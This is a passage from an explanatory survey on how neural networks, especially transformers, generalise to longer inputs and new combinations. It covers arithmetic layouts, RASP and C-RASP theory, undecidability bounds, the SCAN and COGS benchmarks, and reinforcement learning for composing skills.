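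Dropout had the opposite effect from weight decay. At each training step, it sets a random fraction p of the values inside the network to 0 and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. Vasylenko and colleagues found that its usual position in a transformer causes a mismatch between training and use, when dropout is off. Dropout increases the overall size of the values, and the next operation divides them by that size. If p is 0.1 and dropout affects all the values, the average signal is about 5% weaker in training than in use. Applying dropout after the division removes this difference.

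With dropout in the new place, a 3-billion-weight model found a planted sentence with perfect accuracy in texts 64 times longer than those in its training. Some of its layers also used windowed attention, so the result cannot be credited to dropout alone. These tests measure retrieval and the handling of long texts, and they don't show whether the same settings would help with carrying in arithmetic. On modular addition, models answered unseen sums correctly only after very long training, and those sums were no longer than the ones in training.

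### Multiplication and its layout

Multiplication requires more bookkeeping than addition. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from 0 at the right. The total in column k is

tₖ = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from column k − 1).

In long multiplication, the last digit of each column's total goes into the answer and the rest becomes the carry for the next column. For 34 × 27, the columns give 4 × 7 = 28, then 3 × 7 + 4 × 2 + 2 = 31, then 3 × 2 + 3 = 9, so the answer is 918. For two four-digit numbers, the middle column adds four products and a carry that depends on all the columns to its right.

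A transformer can fail to learn multiplication even at a single fixed length. Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues trained models with 2 to 12 layers to multiply two four-digit numbers, and none reached 1% accuracy, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* Another model reached 100% after training with written steps that the researchers gradually removed until it gave the answer directly. They could read the running column totals from this model's internal state, but not from those of the failed models. When they also trained the failing two-layer design to predict the running totals, it reached 99%.

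The network was therefore large enough. The researchers' paper, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), attributes the failure to the standard training method, which rewards predicting the next token and does not lead the model to connect distant digits. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) finds a similar weakness in models with about 10 million weights. These models learned the smaller multiplications but faltered when they had to add as many as nine results at once without intermediate totals.

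Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency in multiplication comes from how the numbers are written. When they are written on a single line, digits that must be combined are far apart. Wei places the product of every pair of binary digits on a grid, with aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, every value outside column 0 moves one row down and one column to the left, so all the products for one place value arrive in the same cell of column 0. Each cell in column 0 passes its carry to the cell below. Every update therefore depends only on a cell and its immediate neighbours.

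A network with 321 parameters learned this update from numbers of 2 to 6 bits (binary digits). Applied repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error. Wei tested 50 random pairs at each of the larger sizes, too few on their own to rule out an error rate of a few per cent. Three small transformers and two other designs, given the same grid and training, each learned the single step perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to repeat it. Wei attributes the failures to how softmax weights change with input size, but no experiment isolates that cause.

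The grid and the training method supply most of the rule:

- The grid starts with all the digit products already worked out, so the network never multiplies.
- The layout brings products with the same place value together.
- Each cell holding a value v also shows the network cos(πv), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.
- After every step, the program rounds the values to whole numbers, so small errors cannot build up.
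- For training, a hand-written version of the algorithm supplies the correct next step from random intermediate states.

The digit that stays in a cell is (1 − cos(πv))/2, and the carry is half of what remains of v after subtracting that digit. Both are weighted sums of numbers that the network already receives, so the main thing left for it to work out is which cells are in column 0.

The values also stay small at every length. A cell in column 0 can keep 1, receive a carry of 1 and receive one arriving product, so it never holds more than 3. The correct update there depends on the cell's own value, the value above it and the arriving product, which makes at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cases. The network takes all nine cells of a small square as input, which allows more combinations, but still only a few thousand however long the numbers are. If it handles all of them correctly, it is exact for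 numbers of any length, and someone could check this by testing every combination instead of sampling long products.

Shintani's networks had all the local cases but lacked the procedure for combining them. Wei supplies that procedure, so the network only has to learn the local cases. The grid experiment shows that a network can learn a small local rule exactly and apply it thousands of times, but not that it can work out how to multiply from questions and answers.

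Wei is right that the distance between related digits depends on the layout, but "mirage" goes too far, because information from the lowest digits still has to reach the highest ones. On the grid, covering that distance takes time, and the 4,096-bit products took 4,106 steps. Wei and the Chicago researchers both use intermediate results as training targets, though only Wei's result concerns longer inputs. The Chicago researchers supply running totals for four-digit numbers, while Wei supplies complete steps and uses a design that has to treat every place alike.

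The same principles work for addition. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), Wei reports perfect accuracy on million-digit sums after training on 16-digit ones. The network applies one local rule at every position and rounds its values to discrete states. These principles are more convincing as a description of column addition, which is local, uniform and discrete, than as physical laws that any generalising system must obey, as Wei presents them. The looped transformers are a counterexample to Wei's other claim, that any accuracy below 100% proves a network has not learned the rule at all. Restoring a damaged state was enough to recover most of their correct steps.

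*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains small controllers to imitate an expert procedure on numbers of at most 3 digits for addition and 5 for multiplication. Several runs could then handle 5,000-digit additions and 1,000-digit multiplications, the largest tested, but others could not. The outcome depended on the training schedule, and more training did not always help. The paper also constructs spurious controllers that reproduce the expert's examples equally well, so even a record of every step on short numbers does not determine which rule a network will apply to long ones.

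## What theory says about which tasks extend to longer inputs

Without special encodings or layouts, ordinary transformers can perform some tasks on inputs much longer than those they were trained on, but they fail at others, such as addition, when the numbers are only a few digits longer. A theory of length generalisation should predict, before anyone trains a network, which tasks will extend to longer inputs. The leading approach is to ask whether a short program can solve the task at every length using only operations that a transformer can easily perform.

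### A programming language for transformers

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. It can apply a function to each item separately, or let each position collect values from other positions, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

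With the right weights, a transformer could run some RASP programs that it is unlikely to learn through training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a restricted version called RASP-L (L for "learnable"). It allows only small whole numbers and limits what a program can do with positions. A program can compare two positions or step to the next one, but it cannot halve a position to find the middle of the input.

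They conjecture that a transformer that has learned its training distribution almost perfectly is likely to generalise in length under three conditions:

- A single setting of the weights can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program solves the task.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs.

The underlying claim about inductive bias is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. Zhou and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, using transformers with learned position signals. They shifted the training examples to different places in the input window so that training adjusted the signal for every position.

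| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to 10 |
| Copy a list without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
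| Copy a list of two repeating symbols | No | Failed |
| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

The two copying tasks show why some tasks extend to longer inputs and others do not. If no symbol repeats, the network can find the symbol it has just written in the original list and write whatever came next. That search finds several matches when symbols repeat, so the network has to keep track of its exact position.

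Changing a task's format gives better evidence than listing easy and hard tasks, because anyone can draw up such a list after seeing the results. Zhou and colleagues labelled each digit in the parity task and had the network write down the running parity at each 1, which makes a short RASP-L program possible. All their networks trained on up to 40 digits then had perfect accuracy at 50. They also found a form of written working for the most-frequent-symbol task that looks natural to people but has no short RASP-L program, and using it made accuracy worse than using no working.

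Zhou and colleagues also trained a transformer to read 20 binary digits and output 1 only if all of them were 1. The last five digits were always 1 in training, so a rule that ignored them would have fitted the training data perfectly. The transformer still got every test case right in which one of those five digits was 0. A single attention step can search the whole input for a 0, and skipping the last five positions would take a longer program. In Marcus's copying task, by contrast, the network never learned to copy a digit that was constant in training. Zhou and colleagues say that plain feedforward networks also fail their test.

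The conjecture is hard to test because there is no practical way to find the shortest program for a task. Even if nobody has found a short program, one may still exist. Zhou and colleagues also did not define RASP-L formally enough to prove that a task has no program, and their conjecture does not predict how far a network will generalise.

### Counting a's and b's in C-RASP

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed both the missing proofs and the loose definition by using C-RASP, a stricter language that Andy Yang and David Chiang had developed. The C stands for counting. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, and the computer works out the value of each line at every position in the input. A line can do one of the following:

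- check which symbol is at the current position
- combine earlier true-or-false lines with "and" or "not"
- count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true
- add, subtract or compare counts, or choose between two counts

The program accepts the input if its last line is true at the last position. The following program accepts strings with more a's than b's:

1. A = the number of a's so far
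2. B = the number of b's so far
3. M = (B + 1 ≤ A)

On the string aba, the lines have these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | true | false | true |

M is true at the end, so the program accepts aba. On abba, it gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
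| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| M | true | false | false | false |

The program rejects abba, which has two of each letter. None of its three lines refers to the string's length, so it works for strings of any length.

A transformer can use one attention step to tell whether a string has more a's than b's. If every a has the value 1, every b has the value −1 and attention weights all positions equally, the output is the average value, which is positive exactly when there are more a's than b's.

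### Why parity has no program

A C-RASP program can count the 1s in a string, but it has no operation for dividing by 2 and taking the remainder. It could test whether the count is odd by comparing it with 1, 3 and 5, but this works only for counts up to 6, and each further odd number needs another comparison.

A cleverer program can't avoid this problem if it uses no information about positions. In a string of only 1s, the number of 1s up to position i is i. The result of comparing i with a constant changes at most once as i grows, so a count of the positions where the comparison is true eventually either stops growing or grows by exactly 1 at each step. Sums and differences of such counts also eventually follow straight lines, so comparisons between them eventually stop changing. However long the program is, its answer must therefore settle on "true" or "false" for all long enough strings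 of 1s, while the correct answer changes with every additional 1.

Huang and colleagues also consider programs that can use two kinds of information about position. With periodic information, a program can check, for example, whether the current position is even. With local information, it can check what is a fixed number of places back. A program can use periodic information to compute parity for strings of only 1s, because the last position then equals the number of 1s. This does not work once the string contains 0s, since 011 and 111 have the same length but different parity. Huang and colleagues prove that parity has no C-RASP program even with both kinds of information. This agrees with the experiments, in which transformers failed at parity on longer inputs unless they wrote down intermediate results.

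### What the idealised learner assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that a particular idealised learner will generalise in length on every task that has a C-RASP program. For each length n, the learner chooses a transformer as follows:

1. It sees the correct output for every possible input up to length n/2.
2. It considers only transformers that reproduce all these outputs exactly.
3. Among them, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalises attention that depends on the distance between far-apart positions.

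By the theorem, once n is large enough, the transformer chosen from inputs up to length n/2 is correct on all inputs up to length n. The proof uses a limit on the complexity score, which leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length and is discarded when the learner is given inputs of that length, so only correct algorithms remain once the inputs are long enough.

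No real training procedure meets these assumptions. There are over a quadrillion binary strings of length 50 alone, and gradient descent does not search for the lowest complexity score. The theorem also requires the transformer's internal procedure to be the same wherever the input starts, and it covers only learned position signals or none at all. It does not establish how large n has to be.

Some tasks have no C-RASP program. To process the second half of an input, a program needs little more information about the first half than the current values of its counts. A count up to 1,000 fits in ten binary digits, so ten such counts take 100. Copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 binary digits requires all 1,000 of them, so a program with ten counts must fail, and any fixed number of counts is too small for some length. Huang and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that no C-RASP program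 can copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of any length. This is consistent with the transformers that learned to add 100-digit numbers, because those used hints or position encodings that line up the digits.

To test their predictions, Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The tasks included 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. At each step, the network had to say which symbols could come next, and one mistake anywhere in a string counted as failure. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The networks generalised to the longer inputs on those 13 languages but not on the other four.

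One of the failures is surprising because the rule is so simple. The network reads a string of a's, b's and e's and has to tell whether the last symbol other than e is a b. This requires remembering only one symbol, and older recurrent networks do well on the same set of languages. All the tasks are within TC⁰, the upper limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass, so that limit does not explain which ones fail.

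This is the best predictive record of any theory of length generalisation so far, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers tried different training settings until they found one that worked well on lengths up to 100, so the results apply to well-tuned transformers and may not hold for a typical training run. No one has yet proved that a task without a C-RASP program can never extend to longer inputs.

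### How long the training strings must be

The theorem for the idealised learner guarantees success only once the training strings are long enough, so it is of little use unless we can work out how long that is. This length is called the length complexity. For programs up to a given size, it is the shortest length for which any two programs that agree on every string up to that length also agree on all longer strings.

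For example, a program that accepts strings with at least 1,000 a's and one that requires at least 1,001 give the same answer on every string of up to 999 symbols. The shortest string that separates them is a row of 1,000 a's. Both programs are small because 1,000 has only ten digits in binary, and each further digit roughly doubles the length needed to separate such a pair.

A learner that could calculate the length complexity could, in principle, list all programs up to the given size, collect the right answers for all strings up to the calculated length, and discard every program that gets one wrong. Any remaining program would be correct at all lengths.

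Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues report in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li showed in 2025 how to calculate a bound on the necessary length in some simple cases. For C-RASP programs with one layer of counting, the necessary length grows with the square of the largest constant in the program. A second layer can count the positions at which a comparison was true, such as those where a's outnumbered b's so far. For a restricted group of two-layer programs, Chen, Ma and Li found a bound that grows exponentially with the number of comparisons in the first layer. The restriction rules out comparisons such as "a's minus b's is at most 4", and Yang and colleagues prove that these programs therefore cannot check whether brackets balance up to a fixed depth of nesting.

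### From two layers on, nobody can calculate a bound

Yang and colleagues prove that without this restriction, no algorithm can compute an upper bound on the length complexity for every program size, even for two-layer programs. The length complexity is finite for each size, because there are only finitely many programs of that size, but it outgrows every computable function.

The proof relies on David Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900. The problem was to find a method for deciding whether an equation such as x² = 2y² + 1 has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no method works for every equation. Yang and colleagues show that a computable bound on length complexity would provide such a method.

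The first step is to turn an equation into a C-RASP program. Any equation of this kind breaks down into smaller equations of the form x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. A string can represent a solution by containing as many x's as the value of x, and likewise for the other variables. A program can check addition directly by comparing the total number of x's and y's with the number of z's.

Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP cannot multiply two counts. The solution is to require the string to have a particular pattern. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string is

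xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The spaces are only for readability. The string has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are there because the program can only count from the start of the string, so it cannot directly measure the length of one block. At every y, it checks that the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that the number of z's equals the number of Z's, which brings the difference back to 0 for the next block. Together with a check on the order of the letters, these checks ensure that each block contains as many z's as there are x's.

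Yang and colleagues then join the strings for the small equations with separators and add a check that each variable has the same value in every equation. The resulting two-layer program accepts at least one string exactly when the original equation has a solution.

Suppose we could calculate a bound on length complexity. We could compare this program with one that rejects everything by calculating the bound for programs of their size and running both on every string up to that length. The equation would have a solution exactly when the two programs disagreed on one of these strings. This would give us a method for solving Hilbert's problem, but no such method exists.

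The result applies to transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, because these transformers can recognise exactly the same sets of strings as C-RASP programs. It also settles a question that Huang and colleagues left open by ruling out any general formula for how long their learner's training strings must be.

A bound does exist if a transformer also rounds its numbers inside attention. Such a transformer can count only up to a fixed threshold. With 1,001 a's and 1,000 b's, for example, the average of the 1s and −1s is about 0.0005, which coarse rounding turns into 0. Yang and colleagues prove that the length complexity is exponential in the size of the transformer, and that this bound cannot be improved much. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can be built to accept only strings with at least 2^p a's. If p = 16, showing that it ever accepts anything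 takes a string of at least 65,536 symbols.

### What the impossibility result means for real networks

The theorem shows that no one can calculate, from a network's size alone, how long the tests must be before a perfect score proves the network right at every length. It does not show that most tasks need very long training strings, because the impossible cases come from programs built to encode equations. For simpler tasks, short strings can be enough. For example, the string ab distinguishes "more a's than b's" from "at least as many a's as b's". The theorem also concerns only perfect learning, so a network could still be right on nearly all long inputs.

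Yang and colleagues point out that their learner has every example up to the chosen length and uses them perfectly, so a guarantee that is impossible for it is also impossible for ordinary training. This is right, but a real network whose inductive bias favours the correct rule may still learn it from short examples, though without any guarantee that it has.

They also suggest that the need for extremely long strings may help explain why trained transformers eventually fail as inputs grow. This is possible, since a large network can represent many wrong rules that agree with the right one up to great lengths, but the theorem does not show that training produces such rules. For simple tasks, the more likely cause seems to be that attention spreads over more and more tokens.

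How far the theorem applies to real designs depends partly on whether they can make sharp distinctions. Zachary Izzo, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee found computable bounds for some one- and two-layer transformers whose internal functions cannot jump. Yang and colleagues think such jumps are probably needed to check that two counts are exactly equal, which the encoding of equations requires. Restricting each step to a small local view, as in Wei's multiplication grid, can also make a finite set of tests sufficient.

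### A few long strings or many short ones

A developer with limited training data has to choose between more strings and longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, analysed this choice for transformers that round all their numbers, including those inside attention, and use no position signals. They found that lengthening strings can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

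One of their tasks is to tell whether a string contains every letter of an alphabet. With a 15-letter alphabet, only about three in a million random strings of length 15 do, compared with about 78% of those of length 60. Four strings of length 60 are therefore likely to include about as many positive examples as a million strings of length 15.

The general argument compares the trained transformer with the correct one as both read a string. Henry and colleagues show that a simple machine can track whether they have disagreed yet, and that this machine never returns to a state it has left. It can therefore change state at most some number of times, C, which depends on the size of the two transformers. If the alphabet has s letters and the string is random, each new letter has at least a 1/s chance of moving the machine on, until it reaches a state it can never leave. Let a(K) be the chance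 of at least C successes in K tries when each succeeds with probability 1/s. With N training strings of length up to K, the error rate on strings of any greater length is, with high probability, at most

constant / (N × a(K)).

The constant depends on the sizes of the transformers and the confidence required. For two letters and C = 20, a(20) is about one in a million and a(40) is about 56%. Doubling the length from 20 to 40 therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of more than 500,000. Lengthening the strings beyond 40 helps little, because a(K) cannot exceed 1. The theorem gives no guarantee for strings shorter than C, however many there are. For a fixed total number of tokens, the best length is roughly s × C.

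Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on three kinds of task and tested them on strings five times longer than those in training. Using longer training strings sharply reduced the number of strings needed, as the theory predicts, and more complex target rules required both longer strings and more of them. The size of the network being trained mattered much less than the bounds suggest. The researchers counted only runs with perfect accuracy on the training data, so the experiments do not show how often training reaches that accuracy.

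The theory cannot yet give a number for the best length, because its constants become enormous at ordinary numerical precision. It also assumes a learner that tries random weights until some fit the data. Standard attention uses more computation per token on long strings, so a limit on tokens is not equivalent to a limit on computation.

In arithmetic, length matters mainly because longer examples can contain rarer events, such as long runs of carries. Developers can often add these events to the training data directly. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on sums that deliberately included carry runs of every length, with the digits labelled and the leading digit written first. These transformers learned to add longer numbers than those in training, whereas transformers trained on random sums in the same format failed completely on long carries. Their counting experiments also suggest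 that training examples should vary in length, because networks did not generalise at all when every example was equally long.

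## New combinations of familiar parts

A network can fail on a short input made of familiar parts because those parts are combined in a new way. Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle such combinations. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a person who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni created a test of this ability that anyone could run on a trained network.

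### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni's dataset, SCAN, comes from their paper *Generalization without Systematicity*. It contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions it calls for. A verb such as "walk", "run" or "jump" can take a direction, "twice" or "thrice", and the words "and" and "after" join two commands:

- jump → JUMP
- jump twice → JUMP JUMP
- jump left → LTURN JUMP
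- walk after jump twice → JUMP JUMP WALK

They trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for such tasks, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the average accuracy of the best network design for each split.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
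| "turn left" alone, and everything without "turn left" | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "jump" alone, and everything without "jump" | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last split, the networks had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and could translate "jump" on its own, yet they almost never produced JUMP JUMP for "jump twice". The contrast with "turn left" suggests that this is because JUMP occurred in training only as the complete answer to a one-word command. LTURN, the action for "turn left", also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce it within longer sequences. A rule that "jump" never combines with anything fits the training examples perfectly, much as writing a final 0 fitted Marcus's even numbers.

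Two later datasets are closer to real language. In CFQ, which Daniel Keysers and colleagues at Google published in 2020, a network must translate questions about films and people into database queries. Its splits keep the frequency of individual words and rules nearly the same in training and testing, while making their combinations as different as possible. Networks scored above 95% on random splits and below 20% on these. In COGS, by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a network must produce the logical form of English sentences. A noun such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35% on the new ones.

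Some of this failure came from how researchers trained the networks. In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81% with a few ordinary changes, including a position encoding based on distances between tokens and much longer training. Researchers had been stopping training when the score on in-distribution data levelled off, while the score on new combinations was still rising. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google solved at least 99% of SCAN, including the length split, by giving a large language model 14 worked examples and having it break each command into smaller ones. SCAN had been public for four years by then, and the model may have seen it in training, but the earlier score of 1.2% was clearly not a limit on neural networks in general.

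### Practising on invented languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni offered their own remedy, which they call meta-learning for compositionality. To train a network to combine new words, they used 100,000 small problems, each with its own randomly generated grammar, instead of many examples from one language. Because a word's meaning could change from one problem to the next, storing it in the weights did not help. The network had to infer the meaning from a few study examples supplied with the question.

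One of the invented languages, which they also gave to people, uses coloured circles as its outputs:

- dax → red
- lug → blue
- wif → green
- zup → yellow
- lug fep → blue blue blue
- wif blicket dax → green red green
- lug kiki wif → green blue

A learner has to infer that "fep" repeats the word before it three times, that "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and that "kiki" reverses the order. It should then translate "zup fep" as yellow yellow yellow, even though it has only seen "zup", which means yellow, on its own. This is the same problem as "jump twice", but with a new vocabulary each time.

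The 25 people who took the test saw 14 study examples and gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time. The network, a transformer with about 1.4 million weights, did so 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the study examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. Both made similar errors, sometimes treating a function word such as "fep" as if it named a colour, or keeping the colours in the order of the words when "kiki" should have reversed them. Lake and Baroni deliberately included mistakes of these kinds in some of the network's training answers, which makes the similarity in errors weaker evidence. In another experiment, they asked 29 people to guess what made-up commands meant with no examples, and 17 gave a set of answers that followed three simple preferences, such as using one symbol per word. The network often did the same after training that included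 these preferences.

Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN, shuffling the meanings of the verbs from one problem to the next. The error rate fell below 1% on combinations such as "jump twice" and on COGS sentences that put a familiar word in a new role. But the network got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and on COGS sentences nested more deeply than any in training.

Those total failures support the main objection to the result, that the network generalises only within the family of tasks it practised. The test grammars were new, but they came from the same procedure as the training grammars. If we count each whole problem as one input, the test was in-distribution. Lake and Baroni accept this, and say the method does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation the network has not practised.

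How much the objection matters depends on the claim. The network's success refutes the idea that standard designs cannot learn to use a new word systematically after a single example. People also come to such tests with years of practice in learning words, and Lake and Baroni suggest that this practice may be where the human ability comes from. But practising one form of recombination does not give the network a general ability to recombine things, so engineers have to foresee which kinds of combination will matter and generate practice examples for each.

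### Chain of thought outside its training distribution

Language models train on far more varied text than SCAN, and they can write out intermediate steps. This could make a new combination easy, because each step is familiar by itself. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues tested this with small transformers they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Each task applied two operations in sequence to a four-letter string, and the models wrote out both results. Each operation either shifted every letter thirteen places in the alphabet or moved the first letter to the end.

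Every answer was right when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training. When the researchers trained on three of the four ordered pairs and tested on the fourth, which was moving a letter twice, accuracy fell to 0.01%. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none of the shorter or longer ones right, and they tended to add or drop letters so that their output had the familiar length. Small changes to the wording of the prompt also lowered accuracy, mostly when they affected the letters or the names of the operations. Brief extra training on a few examples of the new kind usually restored accuracy.

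Sometimes a model wrote the wrong intermediate step and still reached the correct answer, because these two operations give the same result in either order. For example, APPL becomes CCYN whether we replace the letters first or move the A to the end first.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and is fragile outside them. This is convincing for their models but much less so for "LLMs" in general, as in the title, because a model trained on only two operations and one string length gets no practice with variation in either. Lake and Baroni's network generalised to new words because its training varied them. The experiment does establish that written steps don't produce systematic generalisation by themselves.

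### Rewards for combining skills

In reinforcement learning for reasoning models, a model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Critics have argued that this can only bring out abilities the model already has, since an attempt must succeed before training can reward it. Problems that combine familiar skills are a natural way to test this claim.

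In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, presented at ICLR 2026, Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. They taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of string operations with meaningless names such as func_16, first showing the definitions and then withholding them. Reinforcement learning on single operations barely improved the model's accuracy on nested ones. Reinforcement learning on nestings of two also improved its accuracy on deeper nestings of operations it had never combined in this training, to about 30% on three levels and 15% on four. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions to the same nestings of two never exceeded 2.6% on three levels. Reinforcement learning on nestings of two therefore taught the model something about combining operations, but it still got most of the deeper nestings wrong.

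Nesting is a simple way to combine operations, since each result feeds into the next. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a task in which the shape of the combination varies. The model gets a few whole numbers and has to combine them all with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 can make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern A/(B − C/D), and the researchers treat algebraically equivalent patterns as the same.

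Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers. In one experiment, they removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, along with all its four-number extensions. The 1.5-billion model still learned to produce these patterns where they were needed. It could already write such expressions, as expected after training on ordinary text, but had very rarely done so for a puzzle that called for them. The models also improved on larger puzzles. By a generous measure that required only one correct answer in 32 attempts, the smallest model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number ones.

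Some patterns remained harder than others. In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), most of the calculation comes after the first division sign, so a model writing from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before it has written the divisor that makes the division useful. The table shows how often four-number expressions whose last operation is a division were correct when the model chose each shape.

| Numbers on each side of the ÷ | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
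|---|---|---|---|
| Three on the left, one on the right | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Two on each side | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| One on the left, three on the right | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The model with 1.5 billion weights did clearly worse on right-heavy expressions than on left-heavy ones. At 3 billion the gap was one percentage point, and at 7 billion the model did slightly better on right-heavy expressions for subtraction. Park and colleagues call the need to look ahead a fundamental barrier, but a weakness that shrinks this quickly with size looks more like a difficulty for small models. The advantage of balanced expressions is more persistent as models grow.

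### Practising the parts or the whole

If a model could combine skills it had learned separately, a developer could train each skill on its own, which is cheaper and easier to check. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on single steps with training on compound tasks. The tasks involved data structures, the standard arrangements that programs use to store data. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each kind of task, for the same number of training steps. A single-step task might ask the model to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task continues by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

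Training on compound tasks improved performance on those tasks and largely preserved or improved it on single steps. Training on single steps helped much less with compound tasks, giving small gains when the task repeated one operation and little or none when it alternated insertions and deletions. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest on a task that required the model to work on separate branches and then merge the results. All the models were nearly perfect on the single steps of this task, but the performance of the one trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the whole problem grew. The model trained on compound tasks did much better, though its performance also declined sharply.

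Compounding error explains part of this. A second cause, according to He et al., is that compound tasks lead the model into situations that single-step practice may not cover. After six operations, the model has to find and update a list that it wrote itself partway through its working. This is a separate skill, and a model that only ever receives a fresh list never practises it.

Learning the parts still matters. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained a small language model on invented biographies and asked it questions that required combining a remembered fact with one in the prompt. Supervised training on the two skills separately gave only 28% accuracy on new combinations of familiar relations. But a model that learned the separate skills first and was then rewarded on combined questions generalised better to relations missing from its training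 questions than one that started with combined questions.

After direct supervised training on the combined questions, the model tested by Cheng and colleagues scored 90% on familiar paths, 76% on new combinations of familiar relations, and 18% on questions with relations that the training questions never used. They describe this training as memorisation because of the fall to 18%. However, systematic generalisation usually means handling new combinations of familiar relations, where accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, compared with 72 for the unfamiliar relations.

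The benefit of compound practice seems to extend to ordinary mathematics. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. With the same number of training problems, this raised a 4-billion-weight model's average over six benchmarks from 28.1% to 30.3%, and a 30-billion-weight model's from 29.2% to 40.7%. The larger model's gain is probably due in part to a poor starting point, since it had done worse than the smaller one on mathematics after training on the original problems.

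### Recombined skills and new ideas

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used programming problems about bouncing balls to distinguish three forms of transfer. They rewarded Qwen3-4B for writing correct simulators in six basic settings, such as a rotating box, a box that moves sideways or added gravity. Simulators for the first two can share most of their code. They then tested the model on problems outside the training set.

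The model's share of correct programs rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70% on problems that combined two of these features. On harder versions of a single setting, accuracy fell from 50–75% on the easy tier to single digits on the hard one. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a ball whose starting conditions make it repeat the same path forever.

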